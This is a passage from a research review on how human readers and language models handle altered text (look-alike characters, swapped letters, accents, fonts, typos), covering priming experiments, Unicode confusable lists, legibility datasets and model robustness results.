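| Unrelated symbols | 581 | not tested |
| Unrelated letters | 607 | 527 |

In both experiments, readers were about 5 ms slower with similar digits than with the identical word, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Similar letters were less effective than similar digits. They made readers 8 ms faster than unrelated letters did, which wasn't statistically significant, while similar digits made readers 21 ms faster than unrelated digits did, which was.

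The researchers tested whether a "4" looks more like an "A" than an "H" does. They showed people single characters for 40 ms and asked them to pick the one they had seen from a pair. People chose wrongly about 44% of the time for both the similar letters and the similar digits, so the two were about equally confusable.

The weak effect of similar letters is consistent with the later result with NEVTRAL, because the raw differences were almost the same, 8 ms and 7 ms. Marcet and colleagues collected about 2,400 responses per condition, compared with roughly 740 in the earlier experiment, so they could detect a smaller effect. However, the earlier experiment replaced three or more letters per word instead of one, which suggests that each similar letter helped less there. Similar letters probably help a little, but clearly less than similar digits.

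In the table's control conditions, unrelated symbols slowed readers much less than unrelated letters did (581 ms against 607 ms). A wrong letter is evidence for some other word, but a stray symbol hardly is. How well readers tolerate a change therefore depends partly on what else the new character could be.

### Missing strokes, extra accents and joined letters

Adding a stroke to a letter may slow readers more than removing one, even though the distance between the two strings is the same in both directions. Solaja and Perea (2026), in *Are letter features weighted asymmetrically during the early moments of lexical access*, tested 45 Serbian readers on Cyrillic letters that differ by one stroke, such as "н" and "њ". When the prime lacked a stroke that the target had, people responded as fast as after the identical word (694 and 695 ms). When the prime had an extra stroke, they took 707 ms,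 compared with 682 ms after the identical word. A likely reason is that readers who see a word only briefly can easily miss a stroke that is there but seldom see one that isn't.

The inequality *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *d*(*x*, *y*) can't express this asymmetry, because an ordinary distance gives *d*(*x*, *x′*) = *d*(*x′*, *x*). A partition can't express it either. Researchers who want a model to match these early effects would need to record which version came first or use a measure that depends on direction.

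Extra marks have little effect in other circumstances. *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš* (Duñabeitia, Perea and Labusch, 2023) reports an experiment in which 44 Spanish speakers saw a string for 750 ms, long enough to read it, and then said which of two letters it had contained. Some strings had accents that Spanish doesn't use, as in "ãmîgô" for "amigo" (friend). The accents had no measurable effect on response times and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was about the same for meaningless strings such as "agimo".

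That last result limits what we can learn about concepts from this kind of invariance. If people ignore the accents just as well in the nonword "ãgîmô", they are ignoring them while identifying letters, without relying on what they know about friends. Adding nonwords to a perturbation test would therefore help researchers tell whether tolerance depends on knowing the word.

Equal response times can also mislead. Fernández-López, Perea and Marcet (2023), in *Breaking the boundaries*, joined two letters of a word into a single new shape, for instance the "i" and "r" of "virtual". Readers responded to VIRTUAL as fast after the joined version as after the normal word. Taken alone, this result would suggest that they identified both letters. But in a second experiment, responses were only 3 ms faster after the joined version than after "vitual", which lacks the "r", and that difference wasn't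 significant. Readers may therefore have got little more than the "i" from the new shape.

### Swapped letters and the cost of jumbled text

A swap keeps all the letters of a word and changes their order. In two further experiments, each with 51 people, Marcet and colleagues asked whether readers tolerate a swap better when the two letters look alike. DERPESIÓN, from "depresión", swaps the similar letters P and R, while EXPUSLIÓN, from "expulsión", swaps the dissimilar L and S. The control primes had unrelated letters in place of the swapped pair. In one experiment people decided whether the target was a word, and in the other they decided whether it matched a word they had just seen:

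| Task and letter pair | Identical | Swapped | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or nonword, similar pair | 617 ms | 621 ms | 636 ms |
| Word or nonword, dissimilar pair | 614 ms | 618 ms | 628 ms |
| Same or different, similar pair | 502 ms | 506 ms | 526 ms |
| Same or different, dissimilar pair | 497 ms | 502 ms | 524 ms |

Swapping letters slowed responses by 4 or 5 ms, much less than replacing them did. In the first task, raw response times were faster for swaps than for replacements, by 15 ms with similar letters and 10 ms with dissimilar ones. The statistical model, which allows for the long tail of slow responses, estimated the difference between these advantages at only about 1 ms, with a 95% interval from −6 to 8 ms. The second task gave a difference of about −1 ms. These results are consistent with a very small effect of similarity, but probably not with one larger than 5 ms.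 One weakness is that the similar and dissimilar pairs came from different words, although the researchers matched the two sets for length and frequency.

Results like these seem to support a message that circulated widely online, according to which readers don't care about the order of letters as long as the first and last stay in place. The message credited the finding to Cambridge University, where nobody had done such research. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured what jumbling actually costs. They recorded the eye movements of 30 students who read 80 sentences, some of them with swapped letters in about 40% of the words:

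| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | none |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Start of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half said they hadn't understood a few of the words. They also looked at the jumbled sentences more often and for longer at a time. The true effect of the jumbling is probably larger, because the researchers changed only content words of five or more letters.

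So people can understand jumbled text even when the jumbling slows them down. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* found the same in younger and older adults, who answered 96% of the questions correctly on average, although letter swaps at the start, middle and end of words all slowed their reading. Readers may not realise that they have slowed down, since people are often unaware of the misspellings, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge.

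Many jumbled words are hard to read even when their first and last letters stay in place. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit points out that "arcdocnig to racreesh" follows this rule but is much harder to read than the jumbled words in the original message. Rayner and colleagues also cite evidence that swapping letters across the boundary between "sun" and "shine", as in "susnhine", makes the word harder to read than swapping letters within "shine", as in "sunhsine".

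Replacing letters slows reading far more than swapping them. They also describe a 1975 experiment in which reading took twice as long when some letters inside a word were replaced with similar ones (as in "pncblem") and four times as long when some at its start were replaced with dissimilar ones ("fyoblem"). A look-alike letter in a hidden prime slows the reader by about 1%. The gap is so large partly because the reader still gets a correctly spelled target after a hidden prime. Masked priming measures how much of a head start is lost, not the effort of reading altered text.

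### How readers might tolerate these changes

In most models of reading, the visual system converts shapes into abstract letter identities, which are the same for "a" and "A" in any font. Later stages encode the order of the letters and identify the word. In one family of models, "cat" activates codes for the ordered pairs CA, CT and AT, so swapping two neighbouring letters changes only one pair.

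Experiments on letter case fit this account well. If readers compared shapes, "kiss" should be a better prime for KISS than "edge" is for EDGE, because K, I and S look much the same in both cases. According to Kinoshita and colleagues, an experiment by Bowers, Vigliocco and Haan found that priming helped both kinds of word about equally. The swapped-letter experiments also fit, since similarity of shape shouldn't matter if order is computed from abstract identities. NEVTRAL shows that the conversion takes time, since readers haven't yet fully distinguished "V" from "U" after 50 ms.

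A second account treats reading as decoding a message received through a noisy channel. The reader has uncertain evidence about which letters are present and where they are, and combines it with knowledge of the language. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(word | input) ∝ *P*(input | word) · *P*(word),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A word wins if it would probably have produced the marks on the page and is common enough to be expected. The most developed version, by Norris and Kinoshita, also ends in abstract letters, so its main disagreement with the first account is over how readers get there.

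This account explains why a "4" can stand in for an "A" when an "H" can't. Someone deciding whether a string is a word expects only letters, so the digit 4 isn't a candidate, and "A" is the best remaining match for its shape. The best match for an "H" is the letter H itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a glimpse of an H-like shape has probability 0.6 if the letter is H, 0.3 if it is A and 0.1 if it is D. If all three letters are equally likely beforehand, the probability of A after the glimpse is 0.3. If the task rules out H, the probability of A rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

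Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction in *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition*. Their 47 participants saw a string such as ABI and then judged whether a second string was the same. A hidden prime made of similar letters (HRL) or dissimilar ones (DWG) appeared just before the second string. For one group, the strings on "different" trials used the same letters as the similar primes, so people had to tell H from A. For the other group, those strings used C, Z, E and Y, so people didn't need to make that distinction.

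Similar letters gave no advantage in the first group (−2 ms) but a 30 ms advantage in the second. Similar digits helped both groups, by 47 and 41 ms. The primes and the correct answers were the same in both groups, so the difference between the groups must come from the alternatives that people had to rule out. This would be hard to explain with a model of reading that has fixed links between letters.

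But swapped letters also pose a problem for the noisy-channel account. If readers are unsure about both identity and position, swapping similar letters such as P and R should be harder to detect, and disrupt reading less, than swapping dissimilar ones such as L and S. Marcet and colleagues found no such difference. They conclude that their results count against versions of the account that closely link the two kinds of uncertainty, but not against the general idea. They also say that similarity may have a brief early effect that response times don't reveal.

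According to a third account, readers store individual encounters with a word, including its font and case. People see ordinary words in hundreds of formats, so their memories of such a word have only the word itself in common and together behave like an abstract code. But if a word always appears in the same format, that format should remain part of what people recognise. The first two accounts don't rule this out, though a strict version of the first predicts that font and case no longer matter once a reader has identified the letters.

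### Case and font in the brain

Researchers can also test that prediction by scanning the visual word form area, a region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere that becomes active when people read. Damage in or near this region can make fluent reading very difficult while causing relatively few other problems.

Early evidence came from repetition suppression, in which a brain region responds less to something it has just processed. *Visual Experience Shapes Orthographic Representations in the Visual Word Form Area* (Wimmer, Ludersdorfer and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier experiments with hidden primes, words shown just before a target without the reader noticing them. In that area, the prime "car" reduced the response to CAR as much as CAR itself did. On this measure, the area treats the uppercase and lowercase forms as the same word.

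Their own experiment found an exception. German nouns always begin with a capital letter, while adjectives usually don't, so *Ball* (ball) and *blau* (blue) look normal and *ball* and *Blau* look odd. The researchers showed 26 German speakers nouns and adjectives with and without an initial capital. People were slower and less accurate with the unfamiliar format, and it produced more activity in the visual word form area. The shape of capitals can't explain the result, because the unfamiliar format was lower case for nouns and capitalized for adjectives. Changing the case of the first letter in made-up words didn't affect response times, as we would expect if the effect depends on having seen the word before.

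Capitals in German also carry grammatical information, however, so the brain may have been responding to an apparent change from noun to adjective. Brand names avoid this problem. Labusch, Perea and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of Font*, showed 36 brand names inside their logos and asked people whether each brand had to do with transport. Each name appeared once in its usual form, once in a font borrowed from another brand and once with capitals and small letters exchanged. The results for the 29 people in the final analysis were:

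| Version of the name | Response time | Correct answers | Activity in the visual word form area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 774 ms | 97.4% | baseline for comparison |
| Different font | 813 ms | 95.3% | clearly higher |
| Different case | 799 ms | 96.0% | inconclusive |

The data were about 160 times more likely if activity was higher after a change of font than if it wasn't, which is strong evidence for an effect. For case, the ratio was 0.85, which favours neither side, and an exploratory analysis found an effect of case in the rear part of the region. These results therefore don't justify saying that the region responds to font but not to case.

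More activity doesn't necessarily mean that the region stores the font as part of the word. On one view, the region compares visual input with predictions from other parts of the brain and responds more strongly to a mismatch. Longer processing could also raise activity, although the effect of font remained after a statistical correction for response time. The experiment had no matching set of ordinary words, so it can't show that brand names are special. Labusch and colleagues cite other work in which some groups of neurons in this part of the brain responded to font and others didn't.

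These experiments suggest that readers learn to ignore whatever varies unpredictably. This agrees closely with the theory of natural latents, in which a summary can leave out the font only if the font varies from copy to copy. A brand's lettering hardly varies, so it belongs in the summary. We would expect a reader who has learned such a summary to respond more slowly to altered brand names, as readers did, although the stored-memories account predicts this too.

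### Consequences for the perturbation test

The theory requires a partition of inputs into groups that people treat as the same, but the experiments show differences of degree. People give the same answer for NEVTRAL and NEUTRAL, for example, with a small delay for NEVTRAL. The researcher therefore has to choose which human measure to compare with which measure of the model. A model's final answers are most naturally compared with people's final answers, and by that standard readers ignore most of the changes described here. Distances between a model's internal states are more naturally compared with response times, and some researchers have compared neural networks with priming data in this way.

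For such a comparison, it is better to predict a ranking than a fixed threshold. If a model processes words as Spanish readers do, NEVTRAL should be closer to NEUTRAL than NEZTRAL is. But this prediction is fair only for a model that receives images, since tokens carry no information about the shapes of "V" and "Z".

Whether people ignore a change also depends on the task. *The Omission of Accent Marks Does Not Hinder Word Recognition* (Marcet, Fernández-López and colleagues, 2021) examines this in Spanish. Leaving the accent off words such as "cárcel" (prison) doesn't slow people who sort words by meaning, or who press a key only when they see a word. It does slow them when they must press one key for words and another for nonwords, possibly because the second key makes them pay more attention to whether the spelling is correct.

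Changing the task can reverse which alterations matter. Adelman and Trifonova (2026), in *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition*, made primes from words with a repeated letter, such as REJECTS. When people judged whether the target was a word, a prime missing one of the repeated letters ("rjects") worked better than one missing a letter that occurs only once ("rejecs"), but it made no difference whether an added letter was a repeat. When people judged whether two strings matched, a prime with an added repeat ("rejectcs") worked better than one with an added new letter ("rejectas"), but it made no difference which letter was missing. Adelman and Trifonova conclude that priming doesn't directly measure how much two representations overlap. If a model's task is to say what a contract clause means, it should be compared with people answering the same question.

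What readers ignore also depends on their experience. German readers have more reason than English readers to notice the missing capital in *ball*. A model trained on German that reacts to it is behaving as a German reader does, and a test based on English readers would wrongly mark it down. Test makers therefore need to say which readers they are using as the standard. They also shouldn't assume that a new font is a neutral change for words with a fixed appearance, such as brand names.

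Finally, priming experiments can't supply a long list of changes that readers are known to ignore. The averages are precise because they combine thousands of responses, but in the NEVTRAL experiment each word received only about ten responses after each type of prime. Individual response times vary by far more than 8 ms, so ten are too few to tell whether readers ignore the "V" in NEVTRAL. To choose individual test items, researchers need a cruder measurement that works for many more strings, such as asking people to identify altered words.

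## Collections of altered text that people still read

Robustness researchers have produced far more altered text than any reading experiment could use, but they made most of it to break models. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, ideally without altering its meaning, so that a model gets it wrong. Such examples are useful for finding weaknesses but are a poor test of shared concepts, because they are selected for making a model fail.

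Suppose a program makes 1,000 edits to film reviews, and 50 of them change the meaning. A model changes its answer for those 50, as it should, but also for 100 of the 950 harmless edits. If the researcher keeps only the 150 edits that changed the answer, a third of them altered the meaning, compared with 5% of the original 1,000. The model's invariance rate is zero on the 100 harmless edits in this collection, but 89% on all 950.

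*CRYPTEXT* (2023) describes a database of altered text written by people. It removes this problem by defining the set of perturbations for a text *x* as *P<sub>x</sub>* = {*x′*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x′<sub>N</sub>*}, without requiring that *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for *x*. Someone still has to decide which altered versions belong in the set.

### The Unicode list of look-alikes

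For homoglyphs, the obvious starting point is confusables.txt, the Unicode Consortium's list of easily confused characters. The list exists to protect identifiers such as web addresses, as Davis and Suignard (2025) explain in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*. One of their examples is "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" in place of each Latin one.

The list comes with a procedure for deciding whether two strings look alike. Take "liаbility" with a Cyrillic "а" and an invisible zero-width joiner after the "b". For text that runs from left to right, a program does the following:

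1. It splits accented characters into a letter and a separate accent. This string has no accents, so nothing changes.
2. It deletes invisible characters, which removes the joiner.
3. It replaces each character with its prototype, the character that represents a group of look-alikes. The Cyrillic "а" becomes a Latin "a", and the other letters stay as they are.
4. It splits accents again, in case step 3 introduced any.

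The result, "liability", is the string's skeleton. The ordinary word has the same skeleton, so the two strings count as confusable. But "l1ability" doesn't count as confusable with "liability", because the list groups the digit 1 with the letter "l", which gives the skeleton "llability". Most readers would still recognise the word, but the list covers only characters that look alike, not every error that people can repair.

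Comparing skeletons gives the kind of partition that the formal test needs. The Unicode Consortium ensures this with a rule that if X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, then X counts as looking like Z. This rule produces some odd pairs. For example, the dotless "ı" counts as equal to "i" because the two look the same under an accent.

Contributors built the list by running programs over many fonts to find identical glyphs, and volunteers, including native speakers of various languages, added more candidates. The compilers then removed a pair only if its characters were always visually distinct at common sizes. This makes sense for security, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary warning but a missed look-alike may cost someone their savings. A false entry does more harm in a test of concepts, because it can penalise a model for correctly telling two characters apart.

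The letter "ſ" is an old form of "s" that eighteenth-century printers used in words such as "Congreſs". Unicode's list of confusable characters maps it to "f", which it resembles, but a separate Unicode procedure for standardising text maps it to "s". This is one of 31 such conflicts that paultendo describes in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. According to the list, "ſame" is confusable with "fame", but it spells "same", so a model that reads it as "same" has identified the letter correctly.

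The Consortium also publishes a stricter list, intentional.txt, of characters that designers would probably draw identically within one typeface. This list is a better source of changes that readers can't see.

### Comparing glyphs in real fonts

In 2026 the developer paultendo tested how closely possible look-alikes match on a screen by rendering 1,418 pairs from the Unicode list using 230 fonts. The test compared the images with a structural similarity index, which measures how well their patterns of light and dark match. Only 49 pairs (3.5%) reached the developer's threshold of 0.7, where identical images score 1, according to the summary in *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*.

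People may be unable to tell some of the other 96.5% apart, since nobody tested this with human readers and the score proved unreliable. The Cyrillic "а" and Latin "a" scored only 0.41, although their outlines are identical in most sans-serif fonts. In *RaySpace*, paultendo attributes the low score to small differences in how the software drew the pixels. The score could also be too high, at around 0.85 for a letter with a dot and the same letter without one.

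Whisper Security's *Whisper visual-confusables (v1.0)* (2026) gives a very different count, with 2,402 pairs from the Unicode list that look alike in at least one of three sets of fonts browsers use for web addresses. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the company started from more pairs and also accepted those that would fool only a quick glance. Still, the difference suggests that the conclusion that most listed pairs aren't confusable results largely from how paultendo measured similarity.

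The two projects do agree that the font matters a great deal. Only 400 of Whisper Security's pairs, about 17%, look alike in all three sets. In *Your font choice is a security decision*, paultendo reports that the Greek "ρ" and Latin "p" score 1.0 in Copperplate, 0.55 in Georgia and 0.17 in Zapfino.

The Unicode list lacks some look-alikes. paultendo compared 12,555 unlisted characters with the Latin letters and the digits 0 to 9, and found 793 pairs that scored at least 0.7. Nearly half involve "l", "i" or "j", since many writing systems have a character that is little more than a vertical line. Others are more surprising, such as a Gothic letter that resembles "x". Davis and Suignard say that characters from scripts in limited use haven't been a priority, which may explain the gap. paultendo attributes it to a list based on formal relationships between characters instead of their appearance,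 but that seems less likely, since Davis and Suignard describe checks in real fonts.

Not all 793 pairs would fool a reader. The program scaled every character to fill the same square, so a subscript 4 and an ordinary 4 scored 0.94. In *When shape similarity lies*, paultendo later found that the characters in 154 of the pairs differ more than twofold in width or height at their natural size, which leaves 639 pairs. Every comparison also had a Latin letter or a digit as its target, as paultendo acknowledges in *Who does confusable detection actually protect?*, so the results are of little use for testing a model against readers of Korean or Arabic.

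### Letter-similarity matrices

Scores for pairs of characters can be arranged in a letter-similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per character. In a matrix based on human errors, the entry in row *i* and column *j* might be

*M<sub>ij</sub>* = *P*(reader reports *j* | character shown was *i*).

For example, the row for "U" might have 0.80 under "U", 0.15 under "V" and 0.01 under "Z" (these numbers are invented). An experimenter could choose "V" as a similar replacement for "U" and "Z" as a dissimilar one, as in the primes NEVTRAL and NEZTRAL. The matrix needn't be symmetric, which is consistent with the finding that extra strokes and missing strokes affect readers differently.

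People can judge all 325 pairs of the 26 English letters. They can't judge the roughly 75 million pairs among 12,287 Unicode characters, so Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, computed those similarities by machine. They drew each character as an image, converted the image to a vector (a list of numbers), and measured the cosine distance between vectors,

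*d*(*u*, *v*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. More advanced image models didn't necessarily give better matrices. In a preliminary comparison of 400 pairs of altered words, the researchers preferred the words made from raw pixel values 73% of the time, and those made with DETR, a neural network for detecting objects, only 23% of the time.

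A matrix of single characters can't capture everything that makes words look alike. "Modern" and "modem" are easily confused because the two letters "rn" resemble the single letter "m". This resemblance also depends on the font. A later method by paultendo compares outlines instead of pixels and gives identical shapes a distance of 0. By this measure, "rn" and "m" are 0.33 apart in Arial and 0.91 apart in Didot.

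### Asking people whether they can read a word

Seth and colleagues used their similarities to build LEGIT, a dataset of human judgments about whole words. They took 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters and replaced some letters in each with similar characters from over 100 scripts. A crowd worker saw two altered versions of the same word, but not the original, and said which was more legible, or that both were equally legible, or that neither was legible. After each round, the researchers made the pairs harder to rank. They collected 30,320 judgments from 150 people.

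The number of replaced letters was a poor guide to legibility. A simple statistical model, given only the fraction of letters changed and each replacement's place in the similarity ranking, did no better at identifying legible words than calling every word legible. Both methods had an F1 score of about 0.67. This score combines the share of words called legible that really are legible with the share of legible words found.

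Comparing pixels raised the score to 0.85, which is some evidence that image similarity tracks human judgment. The best model, a text-recognition system further trained on the human answers, reached 0.91. It also picked the more legible of two versions 86% of the time. But on words with more than 40% of their letters replaced, its F1 score fell to 0.73.

That model could filter candidates for a perturbation test, but people would still need to check the results. About 9% of the test words it classified as legible were illegible according to the annotators. It also has blind spots that a model under test may share, so relying on the filter alone would partly compare one model with another.

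A more basic problem with the human judgments is that annotators said whether they could read a word, but not which word they had read. If "man" becomes "ban", someone who never saw the original will find it legible. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words for this reason, but longer words can be confused in the same way, such as "liability" and "viability". The researchers also showed each word without a sentence around it, which they intended as a cautious test because context usually helps readers. But a word that an annotator confidently misread would still be recorded as legible.

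### Noticing a change and understanding the text

The largest survey of how people perceive adversarial text measured separately whether readers notice a change and whether they still understand the text in the same way. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews of films and services. Nine programs had replaced words in some of the reviews to fool a model that classified them as positive or negative. In the first part, each person saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, never two versions of the same one. They judged whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it.

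People gave the original label to 72% of the altered reviews and 89% of the unaltered ones, so the edits account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of altered reviews that got a different label. The results varied widely by program. With two programs, people chose the original label only 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With four others, they chose it at least 84% of the time, which wasn't reliably different from the rate for unaltered reviews.

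People noticed many more of the changes, identifying 60% of the altered reviews as computer-altered and picking out 52% of the replaced words. They had read in the instructions that a program might have replaced words, so ordinary readers would probably notice fewer.

These results are poor for an attacker who wants to go undetected, but the 17-point drop matters more for a perturbation test. It may understate the problem, because replacing "good" with "superb" shifts the meaning yet leaves the label "positive" correct. The survey covers only whole-word replacements. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out misspellings, reasoning that people detect them easily, so these percentages don't apply to misspellings such as "liabilty".

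### Misspellings that people write

Researchers can also collect alterations that people have already made. *Perturbations in the Wild* describes an algorithm, ANTHRO, that extracted more than 600,000 of them from human writing. Some people misspell words deliberately, for instance to get an insult past a content filter. They expect readers to understand, which is reasonable evidence that at least some do.

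Lay and professional judges compared texts altered with ANTHRO's spellings to texts altered by TextBugger, an earlier program that invents its own alterations. ANTHRO's texts did 50% better at preserving the original meaning and 40% better at passing for human writing. Readers may still notice the changes in a text that passes for human writing, since people often make visible typos. An algorithm matches each spelling to the word it stands for, so some matches may be wrong.

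Spellings that people really use have a disadvantage for testing concepts, because a language model may have simply learned what each one means from its training data. Most of the strings in LEGIT have probably never appeared anywhere else, so a test should report results for LEGIT strings and real spellings separately.

### Building a sound set

The sources differ in what they measured and whom they asked:

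| Source | Who judged | Font | What they judged | Meaning-changing controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode Consortium | Programs and volunteers | Mainly operating-system fonts | Whether characters look distinct | No |
| paultendo | A program | 230 fonts | Similarity of pixels | No |
| Whisper Security | A program | Three sets of browser fonts | Similarity of pixels | No |
| Seth and colleagues | 150 crowd workers | GNU Unifont | Whether a word is legible | No |
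| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 378 survey participants | Matters little for word swaps | Noticing, and understanding | No, only unaltered texts |
| *Perturbations in the Wild* | The original writers, then lay and professional judges | None fixed | Meaning, and passing for human writing | No, only variants of the same word |

The last column is the most important gap, since researchers can't calculate a sensitivity rate without edits that change the meaning.

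Suitable controls are hard to make because edits that change the same number of characters can differ greatly to a text model. Changing the "o" in "form" to a Cyrillic "о" leaves the word readable, and changing it to "a" gives "farm". Both edits replace one character in the same position, but "farm" is a common English word and the Cyrillic version is a rare string. A model might place "form" closer to "farm" for that reason alone.

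A fairer design adds a fourth string, "fаrm" with a Cyrillic "а". The two Cyrillic strings are about equally strange, and each shares the Latin letters "f", "r" and "m" with both ordinary words. The researcher then checks whether

*d*(fоrm, form) < *d*(fоrm, farm) and *d*(fаrm, farm) < *d*(fаrm, form),

where the first string in each distance contains the Cyrillic letter. Each inequality compares one strange string with two ordinary words, so strangeness can't explain the result. To pass, the model has to connect each Cyrillic letter with the right Latin one.

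The researcher should finalize the list of items before running any model. If two characters have identical glyphs in the chosen font, checking the font file is enough to show that readers can't see the swap. For visible changes, people should see the altered word in that font and type what they read, which would catch the "ban" and "man" problem. They should say whether anything looked wrong only after typing the word, because asking earlier would put them on alert. No one should see two versions of the same word, and the controls should be handled the same way as the other items.

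Each item also needs more readers than usual. Seth and colleagues collected three judgments for each pair in their test set, and all three agreed on 49% of the pairs. Even when three randomly chosen readers agree, we can be 95% confident only that at least 37% of all readers would give the same answer (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If 20 out of 20 agree, that figure rises to 86%. Testing 500 altered words and 500 controls with 20 readers each would take 20,000 responses, about two thirds as many as LEGIT contains.

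## Experiments with language models on altered text

Most experiments on language models have used cruder sets of altered text than this, with no human readers and few edits that change the meaning. They still show a good deal about which changes models are robust to and why.

Older systems handled altered text poorly. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) found that translation systems failed on moderately misspelt text that people understood easily. *Bad Characters* (Boucher and colleagues, 2021) found that a single change readers can't see, such as a homoglyph or an invisible character, could noticeably lower a system's performance, and that three were enough to break most of the systems attacked.

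### Invisible characters, typos and shuffled letters

More recent models do far better, but they don't find the same changes hard as readers do. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, altered the wording of GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, in three ways:

- They inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one, including digits and spaces. They picked these at random from the 256 variation selectors, Unicode characters that normally select a particular form of the character before them.
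- They added typos to a share of the words. Each chosen word lost one letter, had another replaced and two neighbours swapped, and gained a random letter, so "world" could become "w0adl".
- They shuffled all the letters in a share of the words, including the first and last.

The typos and shuffling affected only words of three or more letters and did not change digits. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the highest level of each change. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem at length before answering.

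| Model | Unaltered | Three invisible characters | Typos in every word | Every word shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 19.9 | 3.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4 | 36.6 | 6.6 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 70.6 | 16.0 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 35.8 |

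Readers wouldn't notice invisible characters added to a text, but they would struggle with fully shuffled text, such as "A bero tskea 2 tsolb" for "A robe takes 2 bolts". But Qwen3-30B without reasoning solved 40.7% of the shuffled problems and only 2.6% of those with three invisible characters after each visible one. All 14 models and settings in the study did better on the shuffled problems. Zhuo and colleagues judged readability themselves instead of testing people, but that hardly matters for the invisible characters, since people can't see them.

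The model fails on strings that look normal to people, yet it recognises words that most people would have to solve as anagrams. Its failures on invisible characters are weak evidence about its concepts, and they may not even show a lack of ability. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B one worked example of removing the noise, its accuracy with one invisible character per visible one rose from 10.0% to 50.8%. For Qwen3-30B, it rose from 43.4% to 78.8%.

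Regular noise is also much easier to ignore than varied noise. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when every inserted character was the same variation selector, but only 2.2% when the inserted characters came from all 256 selectors.

Misreading seems to explain nearly all the errors. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B correctly wrote out the clean problem in 22.4% of its responses, and 93% of those reached the right answer, about the same accuracy as on unaltered text. When it wrote out a version containing mistakes, it answered correctly only 28% of the time. The researchers used the same model to sort the responses, so these percentages may be somewhat inaccurate.

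Typos harmed most of the models more than the other changes did, probably because a word with a deleted letter and a wrong one has lost information, while a shuffled word still contains all its letters. Similarly, replaced letters slow human readers more than swapped letters do. Each kind of typo used alone lowered the models' accuracy by no more than 40%, with deletion the most harmful and insertion the least.

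Some of the published numbers are doubtful. The paper's text gives Qwen3-30B a score of 57.5% with three invisible characters, but the results table lists that score for the reasoning version with one invisible character. In a further test, the researchers put an irrelevant story before each problem. One of the scores for unaltered text in that test is 3.5%, which is almost certainly a misprint because the scores on either side are 93.6% and 93.2%.

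In the same test, adding the story raised accuracy from 51.3% to about 57% when 70% of the words were shuffled but, strangely, lowered it from 40.7% to about 1% when all of them were. The 40.7% is consistent with the scores of similar models, so of the two figures, the 1% is more likely to be wrong.

### The same text in different pieces

All three changes affect a text model in two ways. They alter the characters, and they make the tokenizer cut familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. To separate these effects, Zhuo and colleagues left the problems unaltered and changed only how the tokenizer cut them. In one version every character became its own token. In the other, they split each word at a random point and let the tokenizer process the halves separately, so "apple" might arrive as "app", "l" and "e". The table again shows the percentage of problems solved:

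| Model | Usual tokens | One token per character | Words split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 | not reported |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | not reported |

Splitting the same text into different tokens may be the purest human-invariant perturbation available for a text model, since every character stays the same. The larger models' scores fell very little, even though "apple" as one token and "apple" as five are entirely different inputs to them. They must have learned that these sequences stand for the same word. The smallest model lost more than half its score, so a language model doesn't have this knowledge simply because of its design.

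Noise hurts performance much more when it shares a token with real letters. When the researchers inserted a visible "A" after each character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. The tokenizer had often merged the single "A" with a neighbouring letter. Once the researchers forced the tokenizer to give every character its own token, one "A" was no longer worse than two.

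### Typos in newer models

Ordinary writing has far fewer errors than these tests. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in 10% of the words. They either replaced it with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or swapped it with the next one ("meltde"). Their most recent model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is no longer among the newest. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense:

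| Model | Unaltered | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
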